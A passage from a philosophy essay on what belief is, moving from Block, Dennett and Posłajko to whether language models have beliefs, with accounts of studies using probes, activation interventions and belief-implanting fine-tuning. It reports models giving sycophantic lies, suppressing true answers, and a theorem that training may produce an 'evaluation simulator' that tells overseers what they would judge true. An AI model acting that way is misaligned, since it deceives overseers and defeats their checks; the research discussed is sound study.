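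Block has three answers. First, his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Second, he thinks adopting the amendment means accepting his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on how a machine produces its replies. Third, he finds the amendment unclear. If a machine only has to delay the combinatorial explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because our own methods might also become unmanageable on long enough tasks.

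Dennett's reply is good as a point about evidence. If something can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, we can be sure that it isn't looking up its answers in a complete list, since no such list could exist. Dennett made a related point about the thermostat, arguing that his apparently shallow test puts severe demands on the inside of anything that passes it. But he also wrote that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a believer, and Block is right to object. If we have to exclude a machine because of how it works, then being a believer involves more than being predictable. The extra condition needn't be very demanding, though. The machine doesn't have to work as we do or have a separate inner state for each belief, and Block himself thinks that Martians with quite different mental processes could be intelligent.

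*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This argument has some merit, since the machine couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list of conversations. Block had already replied that they could make it sound like someone who has spent 25 years on a desert island. But a castaway could still learn the news if somebody told him. The machine could appear to learn it too, but only because the programmers had included that conversation in the list.

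Block also gives an example that doesn't need an impossible list. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Either opponent could predict his moves well by treating him as a brilliant player. Dennett could answer that they have found a real pattern but attributed it to the wrong person. The other grandmaster does the thinking, and if she left the room, the man could no longer play well. This answer seems fair, but to give it we have to ask what produces the moves.

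Christopher Peacocke's example, quoted by Byrne, raises the same question about a whole body. A computer on Mars controls a brainless human body by radio, using a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do, given any past history and whatever is affecting the body now. The body walks, talks and complains about the weather as anyone might, but Peacocke says it is "just a Martian marionette" with no beliefs or desires.

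Peacocke's example is persuasive partly because of the word "marionette" and the distance to Mars. If Martians were choosing each movement as it happened, the beliefs would plausibly be theirs, just as the good moves were the other grandmaster's. But in Peacocke's case a computer chooses the movements, and Byrne suggests imagining it shrunk to the size of a brain and placed in the skull. He thinks this should make no difference to whether the body has a mind, and he finds Peacocke's verdict debatable.

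If Byrne is right about the distance, the list is the only remaining reason to deny that the body has beliefs, and the case becomes a version of Block's. On Dennett's 1981 definition, the body is a believer, because treating it as one would predict its behaviour perfectly. His best defence would be that no such list could exist, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as before. If we replaced the list with a computer that learnt from what the body encountered and worked out what to do, it would be much harder to say why the body had no beliefs, even if the computer stayed on Mars.

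### Beliefs that exist but are not real

Dennett left it to others to decide whether his view was a kind of realism. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko separates two questions that the word "realism" covers, whether beliefs exist and whether they are real. He holds that they exist but are not real, as the philosopher Amir Horowitz explains in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*. By "real" Posłajko means what David Lewis called natural. A natural property helps to explain what causes what, marks a genuine similarity among the things that have it, and connects with properties that are more natural still. Being made of gold is a good candidate, while being either gold or a Tuesday is not. Posłajko thinks that beliefs meet none of these three conditions.

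Posłajko's main example is the belief that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. A scholar who studies American presidents believes this, and so does a student with no interest in politics who once read it somewhere and happens to remember it. But they would say and do different things in most situations, different processes probably go on in their heads, and there is no reason to suppose that the belief feels the same to them. Posłajko concludes that nothing deep unites the people who share a belief.

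Horowitz answers that the two may not share a belief. The scholar's belief may be much richer, with "Kennedy went to Harvard" describing only part of it. If so, the example doesn't show that people with the same belief are unalike. If they do have exactly the same belief, it should contribute in the same way to what each would do, provided their other beliefs and desires are also the same. He accepts that the two might still differ physically, but if that made beliefs unreal, many properties in biology and the properties of software would be unreal too.

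This seems right, and Dennett's stockbroker example makes it easier to see. Ordering shares by phone and ordering them by email are physically different acts, but they have the same effect on the market. Similarly, the scholar and the student would both answer "Harvard" if a quiz asked where Kennedy had studied and they wanted to win. The similarity is modest, but we didn't invent it. Posłajko also argues that the truth of a belief attribution depends on more than the person's present inner state, so the belief itself may not be what makes the difference to her behaviour. Horowitz thinks that whether this stops beliefs from being causes depends on how we use the word "cause".

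Posłajko also argues that everyday talk about beliefs treats them as real in his sense, so ordinary people are partly mistaken and the concept needs reform. *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)* disputes this, questioning whether the everyday notion of believing rests on any particular metaphysical assumptions, even in Western societies. It also reviews anthropological work on communities where people make sense of one another while hardly mentioning inner states. On this view, people talk about beliefs for many purposes, and Posłajko's arguments are a problem for philosophers who think that beliefs are inner causes.

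The anthropological evidence is of limited use, because people who seldom mention beliefs can't show what others mean when they do mention them. The objection is still convincing about the particular commitment Posłajko has in mind. A mother who says her son opened the freezer because he thought there was ice cream in it is making a claim about causes, but she wouldn't have to take it back if she learnt that his sister's brain stored the same belief differently.

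## Attributing beliefs and desires to AI systems

If two people's brains can store the same belief differently, perhaps something with no brain at all could have beliefs too.

In 2023, researchers filled a simulated town called Smallville with AI characters. One started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

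In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call such a character a language agent. At its centre is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word or part of a word. A program around the model keeps a file of what the character has observed and picks out the entries that matter now. The model uses these entries and the character's goals to write a plan for the day. They argue that on most theories of belief and desire, the party planner has both.

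### The case from behaviour

They start with theories that define belief and desire together, by how they dispose someone to act. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, wanting something means being disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Believing something means being disposed to do what would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The party planner fits this description well. It also suits Dennett's intentional stance, because little would unify its many conversations without the goal of a party.

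Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most representationalists should agree, since the agent's file contains English sentences about what it has observed and wants, and these sentences help cause what it does. This is a good argument about anything in the file, and such beliefs aren't hidden, because anyone can open the file and read them. But the planner also acts as if it believes that guests need to know where a party is, which the file may not mention. If the planner has that belief, it is somewhere in the language model, where nobody can simply read it.

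Some theories make it harder for AI systems to count as believers. On Schwitzgebel's account, believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain feelings, so an agent that feels nothing would be at most a borderline believer. A theory that defined belief by the details of human psychology might exclude language agents altogether.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reasons about AI much as he and Dietrich reasoned about preferences in economics. If we can explain a system's behaviour well by treating it as an agent, and especially if we can't explain it well otherwise, he takes this as evidence that it is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Dennett instead treated this kind of success as the definition of an agent. List's version would let us deny that Block's conversation machine has beliefs, because our knowledge of how it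 works could outweigh our success in predicting it.

### Changing answers and borrowed words

A believer's answers should be fairly stable. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a test proposed by Schwitzgebel, in which a model that believes something should, among other things, consistently give answers that fit that belief when someone asks directly. But a language model may change its answer when a user rewords the question or gives it a role to play. Critics, some of whom call these models "stochastic parrots", also point out that the models learn from text by people who had beliefs, so they might produce the same sort of text without having any beliefs themselves.

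Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer the second objection by arguing that we can't tell how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and in the process people came to track the truth about many things. Similarly, a network might predict text better if it tracked what was true. So a model could have beliefs, but its fluency is weak evidence that it does, since a model trained on so much human writing might well be fluent without them.

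It is easier to test whether a model is only playing a role. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They either put the claim in the model's instructions or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. With either method, the model generally applied the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when another model argued against the claim over four turns, the model that had only received instructions often gave it up, as if it had been playing a role, while the model trained on the documents usually kept it.

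The extra training worked less well for claims that were obviously false. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law. This is a little like Geraldine's half-belief that her son smokes.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases to test how consistent its answers were across wordings. In a third of the cases, the model had to judge whether a patient might have kidney disease. In others, it had to identify the werewolf in a game of hidden roles or predict the result of a social science experiment. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on that likelihood.

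Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They calculated the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. The weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

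So the objection about wording applies well to weak models but much less to strong ones, at least for decisions like these. But it isn't obvious what has the belief. In another test, the researchers had two models reason about a case several times from scratch, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. We may therefore need to attribute some beliefs to one run of a model, including the text it has produced so far, and others to the model in general. Otherwise we would count a model as inconsistent when two of its runs had merely reached different conclusions.

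### The umbrella problem

We may be unable to tell what a system believes even if it is perfectly consistent. Suppose a robot can carry an umbrella, which takes 1 unit of effort and keeps it completely dry. It takes the umbrella if the chance it assigns to rain, multiplied by the badness of getting wet in the same units, is more than 1.

One robot assigns rain a probability of 0.1 and getting wet a badness of 20. Another assigns them 0.5 and 4. The product is 2 for both, so both take the umbrella, and both would leave it at home if the effort of carrying it rated above 2. Testing them with heavier umbrellas can therefore reveal the product, but not the probability and badness separately.

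This is the problem Chisholm and Geach raised about belief and desire, with numbers. We can separate the two robots by offering them other choices, but each works only if we assume something further:

| Further choice | Chance 0.1, cost 20 | Chance 0.5, cost 4 | What we must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains | Refuses, since the ticket is worth 1 | Buys, since it is worth 5 | The prize is worth 10 to both, even in the rain |
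| Take a detour costing 10 to avoid a sprinkler that would certainly soak it | Takes the detour | Walks through | The sprinkler is exactly as bad as rain |
| Carry an umbrella costing 10 after a forecast of certain rain | Carries it | Leaves it | Both believe the forecast, and it changes nothing else |

What we can infer from the ticket depends heavily on the assumption. Perhaps the first robot needs money for a taxi when it rains, so the prize is worth 50 to it then. The ticket is now worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the first robot, the same as to the second, and they will make the same choice at any price. We would have to find out separately what money is worth to each of them in the rain.

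With people, we can usually guess such things because we have similar needs. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can do this with language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if they could. They have the same doubt about scoring rules, which pay forecasters in a way that rewards honesty. One such rule pays 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the event happens and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't, where *x* is the probability the forecaster reported. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.1 can expect 0.91 if she reports 0.1, but only 0.75 if she reports 0.5. The higher expected payment gives her a reason to be honest only if she wants the payment.

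Smolin and Wilder instead told the models which preferences to act on. In one version, failing to act when the event was going to happen was *r* times as bad as acting when it wasn't. A model that minimises expected loss should act if it puts the probability of the event above 1/(*r* + 1). They set *r* at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of about 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. If a model orders a kidney test when *r* is 4 but not when it is 2, it seems to believe the chance of disease is between 20 and 33 per cent.

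That conclusion is right only if the model weighs the possible outcomes as its instructions specify. Suppose training has left it with a tendency to treat missed cases as twice as bad as instructed. It would then make the same four decisions if it thought the chance of disease was only 15 per cent.

As a partial check, the researchers also presented the same problem in two other ways, as a bet and as a plain instruction to act above a certain probability. The strongest models behaved much the same in all three versions. Weaker ones often needed a higher probability before they would bet, perhaps because they followed the instructions badly or were averse to risk.

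The researchers also fixed the scale of the belief by assuming that a model's stated probabilities matched its beliefs on average. Although this assumption is natural, a stated probability can leave out information the model uses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' stated beliefs match their decisions. In its heart-disease cases, a model's decision would add no information about whether the patient was ill if its stated probability already reflected everything the model was using. The decisions of GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models did add some information.

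### Reading a model's activations

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking inside the model as well, because researchers can record and change any number in a network, which nobody can do with a living brain. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small separate program that takes one of these lists and tries to work out something about the sentence, such as whether it is true. Researchers usually train one like this:

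1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They give each statement to the model and record the activations in one layer, often at the final full stop.
3. They find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted total is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They test these weights on statements that they did not use in training.

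Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contain two. If true statements produce (3, 1) and (4, 0), and false ones produce (1, 3) and (0, 2), we can separate them by subtracting the second number from the first. The true statements score 2 and 4, and the false ones both score −2. If we draw the lists as points on a graph, the weights in this subtraction, 1 and −1, give the direction in which statements become "more true", so researchers call it a truth direction.

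A common measure of a probe's success is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes in a 32-layer model on simple statements about cities. The probes were nearly perfect on these statements from the fourth layer on. But probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They may have picked up whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

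### What a belief representation should do

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating something inside a model as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser extent:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation do not both count as true, and rewording a statement should make little difference.
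- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it should work for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because we can only train probes on statements that somebody has already settled. Among those statements, the true ones also tend to be easy to check online and believed by most Westerners, so an accurate probe could be tracking any of these three properties.

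The results on coherence and uniformity are mixed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models' representations and treats coherence as a standard for measuring departures. Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction considerably. Their probes also did poorly on harder tasks. One trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was present in a form that the first probe did not detect.

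Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth, including definitions, facts, logic and fiction. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and did well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on detecting what the researchers call sycophantic lying. The researchers asked a model a science question, then repeated it with a user who had an impressive degree and favoured a different answer. They counted it as lying if the model switched to the user's answer.

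Some of these cases may not be lies. A person who changes her answer when someone with a doctorate disagrees may be flattering him, or she may now think he is right. If the model's belief had also changed, a probe for what it believed should not detect a lie. But a probe trained on all the kinds of example together did detect the sycophantic answers, so something in the activations distinguished them.

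Uniformity also seems less essential to belief than the other standards. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a practical requirement, because without it researchers would have to know where to look for each new belief. Someone who accepts multiple realisability has no reason to expect a model to represent beliefs about cities and beliefs about arithmetic in the same way.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

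A model's activations might contain information about whether a statement is true without that information affecting the model's answers.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the model's activations and see what happens to the output. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, researchers tell a model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. They then find its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using this representation as a belief.

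Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran a test of this kind on birth years. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of people born in the twentieth century and trained probes to predict their birth years from its activations. To test a probe's direction, they took the activations for one person, say someone born in the 1920s, and replaced the part along that direction with the same part from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction to represent birth years, it should now give the first person a birth decade closer to the 1980s.

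They measured the average squared distance, in decades, between the model's answer and the second person's decade of birth:

| Direction they changed | Squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7 |
| The most accurate probe's | 13.7 |
| A probe trained with a penalty on large weights | 7.1 |
| One chosen for its effect on the answers | 6.4 |

The probe that fitted the birth years best had no effect on the answers. The other two directions fitted them less well but roughly halved the error.

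Emneby and colleagues explain this with simple algebra. In a suitable set of coordinates, an ordinary probe gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the birth year divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. Another has a variance of only 0.0001 but happens to have a covariance of 0.0001. Its weight is 1, twice as large, although it may be only noise. A penalty on large weights adds a constant to the variance before the division. If the constant is 0.01, the weights become about 0.495 and 0.0099, which nearly eliminates the second direction.

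The researchers fitted and scored the birth-year probes on the same 8,000 names, which inflates the first probe's accuracy. But the same thing happened in a much smaller network where the data included every possible input, so chance in the choice of examples can't fully explain it.

Two other studies find a similar gap for truth. One of them, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), describes a probe that could tell true premises from false ones in the model Minerva-7B with an accuracy of 0.77. On 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the true answer, removing the probe's direction never brought that answer back. Removing a different direction, associated with the false answer, brought it back in 11 cases.

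Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along their truth directions while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction, which was good at detecting every kind of truth, lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, but they suggest that the direction that best detects whether a model is being truthful need not be one the model relies on.

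If changing a representation changes a model's answer, the representation helps to cause the answer. But as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, it does not follow that the model has introspective access to the representation. In one task the study examines, models seem to predict how they will handle a conflict between what they have learnt and what the prompt claims. A simple probe did at least as well using only the network's initial representations of the names involved, before any processing. The models may therefore have been guessing from the subject matter, as one person guesses what another is thinking, rather than reporting anything about themselves.

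### Training a model to tell us

We might train a model to report its beliefs honestly, as Jones trained Dick, instead of reading them from its activations. Jones could check Dick's reports against how Dick behaved. We would also like AI systems to report on things we can't check. AI safety researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

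*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the system considers it the most probable answer given its model of the world and what it has observed. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can give an honest answer that is not truthful.

In one thought experiment, an AI is trained to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer marks every training example correctly. An honest system would get full marks, but so would an "evaluation simulator", a system that always gives the answer the engineer would give. Later, someone shows each system a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system reports the bug if it has found it, and the simulator answers that the code is fine.

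Their main theorem makes this general. It has three conditions:

- Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training, but would make some in at least one other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, so it might produce any of them.

If all three hold, the training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, because the two give the same answers throughout training and so the feedback can't favour either. A companion theorem, which needs further technical assumptions, covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system could learn to predict. Every system that performs optimally in all situations is then an evaluation simulator, since copying the mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly.

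Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to these variables unambiguously, and that the system is not mistaken about what it directly observes. The result holds even though these assumptions make the task easier. But "may produce" is a weak claim, because the theorem gives no estimate of how often training would produce a simulator. A method that favoured honest systems, perhaps because they were simpler or because researchers had looked at their activations, would not meet the third condition.

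In the umbrella problem, two descriptions also fit everything we have seen, but further choices could separate the robots, given some assumptions. A program with a subtle bug would separate the two systems here, but only someone who already knew about the bug could tell which system had answered honestly. Probes have the same difficulty if researchers train them only on statements that people can check, because "true" and "people would judge it true" then match every example equally well. An intervention doesn't automatically help, because an evaluation simulator really would use its representation of what people would judge to be true.

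### What evidence from inside would change

How much these results matter depends on what one thinks a belief is. Rozeboom took a disposition word to refer to whatever produces the behaviour, so for a realist like him, interventions are the best possible evidence. Ideally, pushing one representation towards "false" would change what a model asserted, which bets it took and what it planned, much as naloxone reverses all of opium's effects at once. None of these experiments tests that many effects together. The results on truth directions suggest that if a model has beliefs, it may represent different ones in different ways. Rozeboom could accept this, because he allowed a theoretical term to have more than one referent. But he could not treat the direction found by the best birth-year probe as the basis of anything the model said about birth years, because changing that direction made no difference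 to what the model said.

Dennett would care less about where the representation is. If one number predicts most of a model's 16 answers, its behavior has a real pattern, and failing to find a truth direction would show only that the network produces the pattern in some other way. He would still have a reason to look inside the network, because the honest code-checker and the evaluation simulator behave alike in training but differently afterwards. People who have seen only the training don't yet know which of the two they have, and the activations might help them predict what the model will do next.

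Everyday ways of recognizing beliefs and desires work less well for AI systems than for people. Someone who talks knowledgeably about baking usually believes what she is saying. But we learnt this from dealing with people, and a language model can write just as knowledgeably about baking cakes at 450°F because its instructions told it to. Hausman's argument doesn't help either, because it starts from undisputed everyday knowledge, and there is no similar common ground about AI.

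People who work with an AI agent every day may still get good at attributing beliefs to it. If one of them says that the agent mistakenly thinks a file is in a certain folder, she can check within a minute whether it looks there. It is harder for her to check whether the agent believes a program is safe when she can't judge the program herself. She would have to rely on researchers with probes and interventions, and a belief that we could identify only in that way would, like a germ, fail Mäki's test for a commonsensible.
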